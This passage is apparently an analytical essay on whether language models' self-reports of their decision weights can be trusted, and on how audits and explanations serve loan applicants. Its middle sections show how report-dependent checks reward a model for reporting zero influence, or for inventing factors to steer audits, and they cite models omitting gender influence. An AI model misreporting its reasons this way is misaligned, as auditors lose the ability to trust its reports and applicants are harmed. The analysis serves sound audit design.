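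Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and +50 for natural light. Condo A is larger than condo B by 0.5 of the possible range and darker by 0.6 of the range, and they are otherwise equal. Compared with B, condo A scores (−80 × 0.5) + (50 × −0.6) = −70, so Macbeth chooses B. A model that assumed most people want more space would get his preference for floor area backwards.

Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with the weights inferred in step 4, because a model might not have learned the set weights exactly. Knowing the set weights still let them check that the inferred weights were close to the intended ones. Because the set weights were random, a model could not report them well by guessing what people usually like. The models also couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices, since those were in other conversations.

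| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Set weights and inferred weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and inferred weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the untrained versions and the same inferred weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The trained models clearly knew something about their new weights that the untrained versions did not. Their reports were also far from exact.

### Training models to report their weights

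Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct reports, one for each of 50 characters, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlation between reported and inferred weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the 0.80 for people choosing homes, although about half of those people had used only one attribute.

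The training also helped with choices that the researchers had not taught. They introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and let the models rely on whatever preferences they already assumed for each character. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are harder to interpret because common sense can help. A model may base both its choices and its reports on the assumption that Valjean would want a cheap cereal, without consulting its weights. Some of the improvement could also come from practice with the scale, for instance if the models became more likely to give negative numbers.

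### What one reported weight is worth

Suppose a lender's record lists a weight of −80 for late payments, and the lender's model is about as accurate at reporting its weights as GPT-4o was before the extra training. How far could a reviewer rely on that weight?

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for 0.54² ≈ 29% of the variation in the operating weights. If those weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a reviewer who ignored the report and guessed zero every time would have a typical error of about 58 points. Using the report reduces this to

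58 × √(1 − 0.54²) ≈ 49 points.

If the reports are spread as widely as the weights, her best estimate for late payments is 0.54 × −80 ≈ −43, give or take 49, rather than −80. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that late payments counted in the applicant's favour. With a correlation of 0.75, the best estimate would be −60, give or take 38, and the chance that the direction is wrong would fall to about 6%.

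In practice the reviewer would know that lenders rarely reward late payments, the kind of clue the researchers deliberately removed by using random weights. But the researchers averaged ten answers, and a decision record would normally contain one, which is likely to be less accurate. The inferred weights also have errors, so the true agreement may be somewhat better than 0.54. Even so, a single reported weight would not be precise enough to settle a dispute over whether late payments counted for 40 points or 80.

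A correlation can also be high when the reported weights are consistently wrong. If a model reported every weight at half its true size, the correlation would still be 1.

### Do the reports draw on the weights?

In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau asked in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* whether accurate reports are *grounded*, meaning that they come from the same process that makes the choices. They used similar characters and random weights, but worked with Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download and inspect. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers trained *adapters*, small sets of extra numbers that adjust what each layer does. They trained the adapters only on choices, not on reports.

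Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Accurate reports were much rarer, and in the largest model they appeared late. After 1,000 steps of training, its inferred weights correlated at 0.82 with the set weights but only at about 0.25 with its own reports. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. As with GPT-5-nano in Freedman and Toni's study, a model could choose consistently without reporting its weights accurately.

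In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and inferred weights ended up negative, so higher reported weights tended to go with lower inferred weights. Atkinson and colleagues can only speculate about the reason. When they let the largest model reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, though they tested this on only one training run.

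The layer in which a model stores its new preferences seems to affect how accurately it reports them. When the researchers removed the adapter one layer at a time, the version that reported well responded five or six layers earlier than the one that reported badly. They also retrained a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports became much better when they adjusted only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only the later layers did not help. This may be because the preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use them.

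To measure grounding, Atkinson and colleagues added a small adapter for one new character to the 1,000-step version, which reported badly, and a separate adapter for the same character to the 3,000-step version, which reported well. They kept 32 such pairs in which both models chose well but one reported much more accurately than the other. For each model, they estimated how much each component of the adapter affected the choices and, separately, the reported numbers. They then compared the two patterns of effects, with a score of 1 meaning they were identical and 0 meaning they were unrelated.

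The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In another test, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tried the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that choosing and reporting share some machinery in at least some of the accurate models. However, the 3,000-step version had also trained for longer, which might increase the similarity by itself. Another test avoided that problem by comparing 100 characters within the 1,000-step version, but the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.2, and the lower end of its margin of error was almost zero.

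That weaker result is closer to a reviewer's situation, since she usually has one system and wants to know which of its reports to trust. The measure doesn't reliably classify whole models either, because the scores of the two groups overlap. If the scores follow bell curves with the spreads that Atkinson and colleagues report, a pass mark of 0.2 would reject about 30% of the models that report accurately and accept about 12% of those that don't. Using the measure also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a hosted model does not have.

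Results on Google's Gemma-4 models partly matched those on Qwen3. Only runs of the 31-billion-parameter version combined good choices with accurate reports, and the accurate run that the researchers examined also stored its preferences in early layers. In Qwen3, reports had lagged behind choices, but in Gemma-4 the two either improved together or the reports stayed poor.

### Access or a learned self-description

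A model's accurate report may depend on its operating weights, or the training that changed its choices may also have taught it a matching description of itself. Training on dozens of examples in which Macbeth picks the smaller condo could make a model more likely to pick small condos and, separately, more likely to write that Macbeth dislikes space.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this second possibility *causal bypassing* and accept that it applies to their own experiment. They compare it to a person correctly guessing, from having read a popular psychology book, that she is using a common mental shortcut, without noticing herself use it.

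If the lender adjusts its model so that late payments count for less, a grounded report should change too, but a learned self-description might still give the reviewer the old weight.

The shared components that Atkinson and colleagues found are the most direct evidence for access. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also leans toward access, citing an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking by adding a single learned set of numbers to its internal state. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. I find this experiment less convincing, because numbers that represent risk could shift both the choices and the self-description without one depending on the other.

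Other results show that a correct self-description may require very little. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to answer prompts with arbitrary labels, then asked it what its first or second word would be. The model learned to give the right label without being trained on such questions. It could do this simply by associating each prompt with its label, especially since it was allowed only 50 possible answers.

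Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the Plunkett experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but object that a model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring a decision while making it. Their standard for introspection, which requires evidence that a model has internal representations *about* its own processing, is stricter than a reviewer needs. A reviewer needs only the reported weight to change whenever the operating weight does.

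The obvious test of that is to alter an operating weight directly, without retraining, and see whether the report changes to match. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with much simpler quantities, such as the activity of one artificial neuron. They trained small models to report the quantity, and the reports closely matched it on new text. But when they replaced the quantity with a different value while the model was running, the reports mostly didn't change to match, because the models had learned to rely on clues that normally accompanied the quantity.

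Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including replaced values in the training, although the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. A neuron's activity is very different from the weight of late payments in a loan decision, but the result still suggests a risk in training models on correct reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did. A lender could train a model this way, measure a high correlation, and still have a model whose reports would not reflect a change in its weights.

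A model's accurate reports about one part of its internal processing also don't show that it has access to other parts. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier reading its internal state was right 99.1%. The altered sentence was thus easy to identify from the internal state, and the weight given to a factor may be much harder to find.

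On this evidence, some accurate reports probably draw on the operating weights, but nobody can reliably tell which ones. The delay in Qwen3 shows that a model can have weights without having access to them. The delay doesn't show which of the two explanations is right once the reports become accurate, because a model could also take longer to learn a self-description than to learn the choices.

### From invented characters to a real record

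A lender's model would normally acquire its preferences through general training, past loan decisions or instructions, not from thousands of choices made by a fixed formula. Preferences that researchers install may be easier to describe. In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and other models used these to answer 110 questions about preferences. On average, the descriptions did not help the other models match the choices of the models described. But when researchers had installed a model's preferences through an explicit written policy, its self-description led another model to reproduce that policy's pattern of choices. The study doesn't establish why the other descriptions failed. Plunkett and colleagues also got better results for preferences their models already had, though they asked about only five named attributes at a time.

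Each factor in the experiments also has a single correct weight, because the characters add up five separate effects. In the earlier example, where two warning flags lead to a refusal only when both are present, no single number describes how much either flag counts. A model that reports additive weights well might still give a misleading figure for such a rule.

The models' answers in these experiments also had no consequences. But a lender may prefer some explanations to others, and training could teach its model to give the preferred ones.

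Finally, the models in these experiments had to report something like a coefficient. The researchers did not check whether the models could also report how much a factor contributed to a particular decision. Even if a model correctly reported −80 for floor area, a reviewer would not know whether floor area had determined the choice between two condos of almost the same size.

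## How the choice of checks affects what is reported

In the experiments with installed weights, the numbers the models reported had no consequences. Reported weights start to have consequences when an auditor tests them and acts on the results. Each test takes several re-runs, so across thousands of decisions she can test only some factors. Zhang and colleagues show that if she picks the factors the system reported as important, which seems sensible, she can reward the system for reporting that nothing mattered.

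### How the score works

In their model, a system reports a number p between 0 and 1 for each factor, as its claim about that factor's influence. The auditor can't observe the true influence, Δ, directly, so she runs the case n times with replaced values and calculates D, the share of runs in which the outcome changed. The system's score for a tested factor is

−(p − D)²

and its score for an untested factor is 0. Since 0 is also the best possible score, a test can only do harm.

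Averaged over many tests, the score for a tested factor is

−[(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n].

The first term is the error in the report, which is zero if the report is true. The second comes from chance in the re-runs. With an influence of 0.5 and three re-runs, D can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so even a truthful report of 0.5 always has some loss, 0.083 on average.

The system's report can't affect the chance term. So a truthful report gets the best average score if the auditor picks factors by a rule that ignores the report and every factor has some chance of being tested. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

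Under the natural rule, the report also determines which factors the auditor tests. Suppose she can test k factors per case and makes each factor's chance proportional to its reported influence. Factor j then has a chance of

σⱼ = k × pⱼ / (p₁ + p₂ + … )

and the system's expected score is

−Σ σⱼ [(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n].

If the system reports a weight of 0 for a factor, the auditor never tests that factor, so the system receives no penalty however wrong the reported weight is.

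### Two factors and one check

Suppose late payments and card debt each have a true influence of 0.5 on a loan decision. The auditor can test one of them with three re-runs.

| Report for the two factors | Expected score if checks follow the report | Expected score if each factor has a one-half chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (true) | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 0.5 and 0 | −0.083 | −0.208 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.333 |
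| 1 and 1 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

The true report loses 0.083 under either rule, because the auditor always tests one factor and the re-runs are noisy. An all-zero report loses nothing if the report determines which factor is tested, because then there is nothing to test. If the auditor instead picks a factor by tossing a coin, the all-zero report loses 0.25 for being wrong and 0.083 for noise.

The all-zero report gets a perfect score because Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a report with no important factors triggers no checks. A real auditor would probably be suspicious of a loan refusal in which nothing mattered, and could test a factor at random. That would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. Suppose that late payments have an influence of 1 and the applicant's postcode has an influence of 0.5. A true report loses 0.028 on average, because one check in three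 falls on the postcode. If the system instead reports 1 for late payments and 0 for postcode, the record looks normal, but every check falls on late payments, where the report is exactly right, so the expected loss is zero.

The incentive to stay silent comes entirely from noise. If every influence is exactly 0 or 1, repeated runs always agree, so a true report loses nothing and does as well as silence. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a hiring question whose five factors all have influences of 0 or 1. In this example, a rational system would be indifferent between a true report and reporting zero for everything, so they are wrong to write that it would report zero.

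### Why a bonus produces invented factors

The auditor could try to discourage silence by giving a bonus for each tested factor that the system had reported as having some influence. But the bonus also rewards reporting factors that had none. Re-runs for such a factor never change the outcome, so the system can predict the loss exactly. With a bonus of 0.25, any report above 0 and below 0.5 gains more than it loses when the auditor tests that factor.

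If the earlier example with two factors of influence 0.5 also includes a third with no influence, such as the font of the application form, a true report scores 0.167 on average with the bonus. If the system still reports 0.5 for each of the first two factors but reports 0.16 for the font, it scores 0.175. The false influence shifts some of the checks to the font from the two real factors, where noise reduces the bonus.

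Rewards for checked reports can work if the auditor designs them differently. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies students who grade each other's work as good or bad, with a teaching assistant checking some of the grades. A student earns a reward only if the assistant checks her grade and agrees with it. The chance of a check depends on the grade she reports, but her best strategy is still to read the work and report honestly, whatever the other students do. This scheme also takes less of the assistant's time than checking everyone at the same rate. Checks that depend on the report are therefore not always harmful. The loan example differs because a report there earns the bonus even if the re-runs contradict it.

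### Reserving some checks

Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the auditor's budget for checks that ignore the report. If α is the reserved share and there are m factors, each factor's chance of a test becomes

σⱼ = α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × pⱼ / (p₁ + p₂ + … ).

A true report provably loses less than an all-zero report once α, the share of checks the auditor reserves, exceeds a threshold that depends on the influences and the number of re-runs. In the two-factor example, the all-zero report loses α × 0.333 and the true report loses 0.083, so the auditor has to reserve more than a quarter of her checks. Zhang and colleagues found that 10% was enough in almost all of their test cases, but it would not be enough here. With n re-runs per test, the threshold in this example is 1/(n + 1), so increasing n from three to ten lowers it to about 9%.

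The proof compares truth only with complete silence. Reserving part of the budget still leaves a small reason to understate noisy factors. In the postcode example, with half the budget reserved, the best report for postcode is about 0.48 instead of 0.50, a difference an auditor would hardly care about. To make the exact truth the best report in every case, the auditor would have to choose all her checks independently of the report, or change the score.

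The second option comes from *decision markets*, where people forecast the results of several possible actions and an organiser uses the forecasts to choose one. Only the chosen action produces a result, so the organiser can't score the other forecasts, and forecasters may gain by influencing the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the known solution, in which the organiser picks an action at random, gives every action some chance of being picked, and divides each score by the chance that the chosen action had. The forecasts can still strongly affect the choice.

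An auditor could do the same with factors. Dividing the score by σⱼ cancels the σⱼ in the expected score, so the system can no longer gain by steering the checks. In the two-factor example with only 10% reserved, the all-zero report would lose 0.667 on average and the true report 0.167. But scores become erratic. The all-zero report would escape any check nine times in ten and lose 20 times the usual amount the other time. That may be acceptable for a score averaged over thousands of decisions, but a regulator would struggle to defend using it to set a fine for a single decision.

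### Tests on a simulated agent and five language models

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument on three Qwen models from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. (One of the researchers works at Alibaba's cloud business.) They took 200 problems from each of four public benchmarks:

- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts from several paragraphs
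- StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge.

The models answered each problem and rated the importance of its factors, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. The researchers then measured each factor's influence, normally with three replacements. This produced 4,000 sets of measurements, which they used in three kinds of test.

The simulated agent was a program, not a language model. It treated the measured influences as the true ones and searched for the report with the highest expected score.

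| Rule | Influential factors reported as zero | Factors exaggerated | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks follow the report | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| The same, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Checks ignore the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 63.1% of truthful reports in the first row matches the share of factors exaggerated in the second row, which suggests that 63.1% of the factors had no measured influence. If so, the agent in the first row reported zero for every factor and counted as truthful only where zero happened to be correct. Reserving 10% of the checks raised truthful reports to about 98%.

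These results hardly depended on the scoring formula. With two other strictly proper scores, tested on a smaller sample, the agent still suppressed 39.7% and 26.1% of factors when the checks depended on the report, and was fully truthful when they did not. The definition of a factor mattered more. When the researchers merged the five factors in each BBQ problem into two broad groups, suppression rose from 43.4% to 80.1%, probably because a broad group is more likely to contain something influential. These results mainly confirm the algebra, since the agent only maximises the score.

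The second test gave the language models a menu of possible reports, including a true one, an all-zero one and one that rated everything as important. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose the all-zero report if the checks depended on the report, and almost always the true one if they did not. This shows little beyond the models' ability to pick the largest number from a list. When the researchers removed the rewards and left only a description of the audit rule, the models adapted much less, even though the description stated that factors rated 0 are "essentially never audited".

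In the third test, the models reported over many rounds and saw their running total after each one. When checks followed the report, suppression was more common and the reports were less accurate. The difference was clearer for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a longer, 20-round version. It appeared early and then stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction, not its size. Even in this test, the instructions told the models to maximise their reward, which a lender's instructions would not normally do.

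### Systems that gain nothing from the audit

A language model that writes reasons for loan refusals usually receives no score from an auditor and may have no information about audits. The incentive argument doesn't apply to such a model. It can still leave out an influence by mistake, and checks that cover only the reported influences will miss it.

In one BBQ problem, Helen did badly on the mathematics questions in a job interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths. It reported zero importance for the candidates' gender, but swapping the genders changed its answer. The model had no incentive to misreport, but if an auditor had used the reported importance to choose one factor to check, the chance of testing gender would still have been zero.

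The reserve also has to be much larger to find mistakes than to deter lies. With 10% of the checks reserved and five factors to choose from, a single check would test gender 2% of the time. That risk might be enough to deter a system that maximises its score, but it won't change what a mistaken system reports, and an auditor reviewing one applicant's refusal would almost certainly miss the error. Choosing the factor entirely at random would raise the chance to 20%. An auditor who wants to know whether gender affected this one decision should test gender directly.

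Audit results can also influence a system indirectly. Suppose a lender tries ten versions of its instructions to the model and keeps the one with the fewest failed checks. If the checks cover only the factors named in the model's reports, the lender will tend to keep a version that produces reports naming a few safe factors and omitting the rest. This can happen without any intent by the lender or the model.

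Some developers reward models for passing checks. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this way. They compared each model's answers to a question with and without an inserted word or phrase, such as "secretly" in a story about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when the insertion had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when the answer had stayed the same.

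In this check, the researchers test the inserted phrase whether or not the explanation mentions it, so the model loses its reward if it omits a phrase that influenced it. The correlation between mentioning a phrase and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on questions left out of the training. Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward, such as very short explanations or copying out the question, and concluded that they were not.

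For this method to work, the training examples have to include enough phrases that affect the answer. If only one in ten did, a model that never mentioned any of them would still get the reward nine times out of ten. A model that learns to disclose one kind of influence also may not disclose another. After training on random phrases, Llama showed some improvement on hints about the user's opinion, but Qwen didn't, and training on the hints did not help either model with random phrases. A lender that trained its model only on checks of income and debt therefore could not assume that the model would disclose an effect of postcode.

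### Companies and taxpayers

Companies have more obvious reasons than models to care about an audit. A lender that gains G by hiding a factor, and pays a fine F if an auditor finds out, will profit from hiding it unless

q × F > G

where q is the chance that the auditor finds out. If she tests only the factors on the lender's own list of reasons, q is zero for anything left off the list, and no fine is large enough to make a difference. A US lender can't submit an all-zero report, since Regulation B requires it to give the principal reasons for a refusal. It could, however, do what the system did in the postcode example, and disclose an influence that is safe to test while omitting a more awkward one.

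Reserved checks would raise q, but only for factors that the auditor knows about. She should choose these factors from all the model's inputs, not from the reasons in the notice. Someone who picked at random from the reasons language models gave for their hotel recommendations would rarely have tested list position, because those reasons almost never included it.

The chance term in the score has no exact equivalent for a company, since no sensible regulator would fine a lender because three re-runs came out at ⅔ instead of ½. But a check can still take up an honest company's staff time, lead to legal fees and risk a false alarm. If the company can avoid these by reporting fewer factors, it has the same kind of incentive to do so.

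In tax experiments, Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) found that people complied far more when their chance of an audit depended on what they did than when audits were random, even if the random rule audited half of them. The most effective rule was to audit anyone who declared less than a set amount, although this required many audits.

Tax authorities are suspicious of low declarations, while the auditor in Zhang's model tests factors with high reported influence. She could reverse her rule and test factors with low reported influence, but a system could then avoid being tested by reporting 1 for every factor. Taxpayers have little reason to exaggerate their income, because they would pay more tax, but a lender loses nothing by exaggerating the influence of card debt.

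A lender would do itself serious harm by exaggerating the influence of race or sex, so the tax authorities' approach makes sense for those factors. An auditor can safely concentrate on reports that a protected characteristic had no influence, because no lender would falsely report an influence just to avoid a test. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the reserved checks could favour factors critical to safety or factors that systems have often under-reported in the past.

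*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service selects most of its audits by risk. Each year the agency also selects about 15,000 returns at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It uses these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, to discover new forms of non-compliance, and to train the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits.

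Henderson and colleagues worked with the agency to simulate different ways of choosing audits, using research audits from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave a substantially biased picture of taxpayers as a whole. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. Similarly, an auditor of loan decisions who tests only the factors a system lists may learn how accurate its stated reasons are, but she can't estimate how often it omits a reason.

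The main complaint about random tax audits is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. This objection applies much less to random checks of automated decisions, because the auditor can re-run an applicant's case without asking her for anything. If the lender has kept the model and the original input, each extra check takes only a few more runs.

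## What affected people and human reviewers can do with an explanation

A refused loan applicant may want to know how to get approved next time, or she may think the lender made a mistake and want the refusal reversed. Researchers use *recourse* to mean advice on getting approved next time, and *contestability* to mean her ability to get a past decision reconsidered on grounds that could overturn it. Recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was correct and she has to change, whereas contesting the refusal means arguing that the lender has to change something.

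The same explanation rarely serves both purposes. In the three-factor loan example, the applicant had ratings of 6 for payment record, 3 for card use and 2 for credit history, which gave her 330 points when she needed 460. Suppose a data supplier had added another customer's debts to her file, and her card use rating should have been 8. Her correct score would then be 210 + 240 + 30 = 480, so the lender wrongly refused her.

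A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have produced a different result. Programs that generate them usually look for the smallest change that works. Raising the customer's payment record to 10 takes four steps, while raising her card use to 8 takes five, so the program would suggest improving her payment record. The advice would be correct, but she might spend years paying every bill on time and never find out about the other customer's debts. If the program mentioned card use instead, she might become suspicious, because she knows she owes very little.

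### When a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal definition of a contestable decision. They assume that the lender wants to lend to people who will repay and accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ, say 80%. They then compare three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

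- the ideal decision, d\* = y, where y is 1 if she would in fact repay
- the decision her true data warrant, d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the real chance that someone with her data repays
- the actual decision, d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, which uses the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded data x̃.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the ideal one, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the one the applicant's true data warrant. Say the model gave an applicant a 60% chance of repaying because her record included another customer's debts, but people with her true data repay 85% of the time. The lender's refusal is then epistemically contestable. It is also normatively contestable if she would have repaid, but nobody can observe that once the lender has refused the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks certain to default but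 would later win the lottery. Refusing that applicant would be wrong in the normative sense, although no evidence available at the time could show it.

The standard in this definition is the lender's own aims. It does not cover complaints that 80% is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination, though Freiesleben and colleagues accept both as separate grounds for a challenge.

They identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision.

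*Incorrect data* is the simplest ground for contesting a decision. If a rejected loan applicant proves that the debts in her record are not hers, and the model approves her without them, she has shown that the refusal was wrong, assuming that the model judges correct data correctly. The lender can't dispute this assumption without casting doubt on its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the data the lender used and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

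*Overruling evidence* is a relevant fact that the model doesn't use. A student accused of cheating by detection software could present handwritten notes and early drafts. The model can't take these as input, so the student has to persuade a person that they matter.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often, on average, if the probabilities are accurate. This holds for a threshold of 50% but not in general. Suppose 170 of 200 applicants (85%) would repay. A lender with an 80% threshold approves them all and makes 30 bad loans. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups of 100, in which 75 and 95 people would repay. The lender now refuses everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. It makes 75 wrong refusals and five bad loans, or 80 wrong decisions instead of 30. It is still better off by its own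 standard, because an 80% threshold treats one bad loan as being as bad as four wrong refusals. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims but can increase the number of people it wrongly refuses. An individual applicant is in a better position, since she can choose to submit only evidence that helps her.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models can produce different decisions for the same loan applicant. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, so the lender could have ended up with a different model. If 30 of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse her, at least 30% of them give the wrong answer, whichever answer is correct.

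The split shows that her result depended partly on luck in training, which is a good reason for a person to look at her application. It doesn't mean that she should have been approved, or that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, the lender's model is one of the 70 that got it right.

### Which errors a counterfactual can expose

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. In one example, they trained a decision tree on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. It refused a person who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It is odd for a larger loan to be easier to get, and requests this similar should surely get the same answer. So the model is wrong about at least one of them, but the mistake could be the approval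 at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, also indicated that asking for more money helped this applicant. This is even weaker evidence, because a model can misjudge the chance of repayment without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold. The applicant would have had a stronger complaint about the model as a whole. The model classified 68% of the test cases correctly, and since 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

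Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful, largely because they set a lower standard. They ask for information that would justify a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to justify a reversal. The odd result at 1,382 could justify a review without justifying a reversal. Huang and Grote also include discrimination, which makes counterfactuals more useful.

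One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. He could challenge a rejection only if a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that his disorder had lowered his result and did not affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the point about his work. The statement "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough to challenge a rejection without further evidence.

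Counterfactuals can also reveal that a generally sound pattern does not fit someone. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He has a good argument that the prediction is wrong for him, but he needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to make it.

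Counterfactual explanations are least useful for finding errors in the data. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio, a counterfactual will help her only if it happens to mention that ratio. The bank could instead show her the figures it used and ask whether they were correct, which would also reveal any other errors.

Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and the lender may choose which one to disclose. Even an honest lender could miss discrimination by testing one factor at a time. As with the two warning flags, changing an applicant's sex or ethnicity alone might not reverse the refusal, even though changing both together would.

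Huang and Grote therefore want affected people to put their own questions to the model, several times, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Without that help, Behm might not have thought to ask about the personality test. They accept that the number of questions has to be limited, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. In the three-factor score, three statements about what would have been enough narrowed down all the coefficients. Case workers also cost money, and counterfactuals seemed attractive partly because they cost so little to generate.

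### Which grounds need the weights

The wrongly refused applicant could make several arguments, and most of them don't depend on how much each factor counted.

| Her argument | What she needs | Does she need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The card debt belongs to someone else | Her recorded data, and a re-run with the correct figure | No |
| A man with the same file would have got the loan | A re-run with her sex changed | No |
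| Equally good models would have approved her | Those models' decisions about her | No |
| A long stay in hospital explains her late payments | Proof of the stay, and a reviewer who may consider it | No, but the reviewer has to decide how much it matters |
| The lender used a factor that should count for nothing | That factor's coefficient, or re-runs that show the score | Yes, at least whether it is zero |
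| The formula counts card use too heavily | The coefficient, and evidence of how well card use predicts repayment | Yes |

An applicant who argues that her sex affected a lender's decision doesn't need to show where sex ranked among the lender's reasons. Huang and Grote make the same point about race. They think an applicant should be able to contest a rejection if she would have succeeded as a member of another race, even if something else was the primary reason. The test is whether the trait influenced the outcome, so she doesn't need to know its coefficient or contribution.

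That test can miss a factor that had weight but did not decide the outcome. If the lender had deducted 20 points because the applicant is single, removing the deduction would raise her score from 330 to 350, and the lender would still refuse her. A re-run that returned only "approve" or "refuse" would show no difference. If the law forbids giving marital status any weight at all, she needs to see the score or the formula to check for this.

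The complaint about card use is the hardest to make. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, a badly chosen coefficient is one way for the model's estimate of her chance of repaying to differ from the real chance. She can't show from her own file that the coefficient is badly chosen, because she would need the repayment records of many other borrowers to work out how much card use should count. A typing error in the formula would be easier to show, since she could compare the formula in use with the one the lender had approved.

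### Does the stated reason have to be the real one?

Re-running a decision can test whether a stated reason operated. Some researchers think that a reason can be useful even if it did not.

Babic and colleagues, who prefer justification to explanation, use a philosophical distinction between *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, and *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and the donation service will test for it. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he is putting other people at risk and his doctor could have done the test. Babic and colleagues think that methods such as LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. A justification is only supposed to provide normative reasons, so they see no problem in principle with writing it after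 the decision. A written justification gives critics something specific to challenge, and having to write it may give the people responsible a chance to stop and think.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, reach a similar position from a theory of accountability. On this theory, someone is accountable if they have to explain their conduct to a *forum*, such as a regulator or an auditor, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum judges the explanation it receives rather than an inner process it can't observe. Nguyen and colleagues would treat a language model's stated reasons as testimony, even if the model writes them after making its choice.

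The opposing argument is that if a stated reason played no part in a decision, rebutting it does not challenge the decision's real basis. Huang and Grote come close to this argument when they discuss Behm. If a better test result would not have got him an interview, they find it difficult to see how he could build his case.

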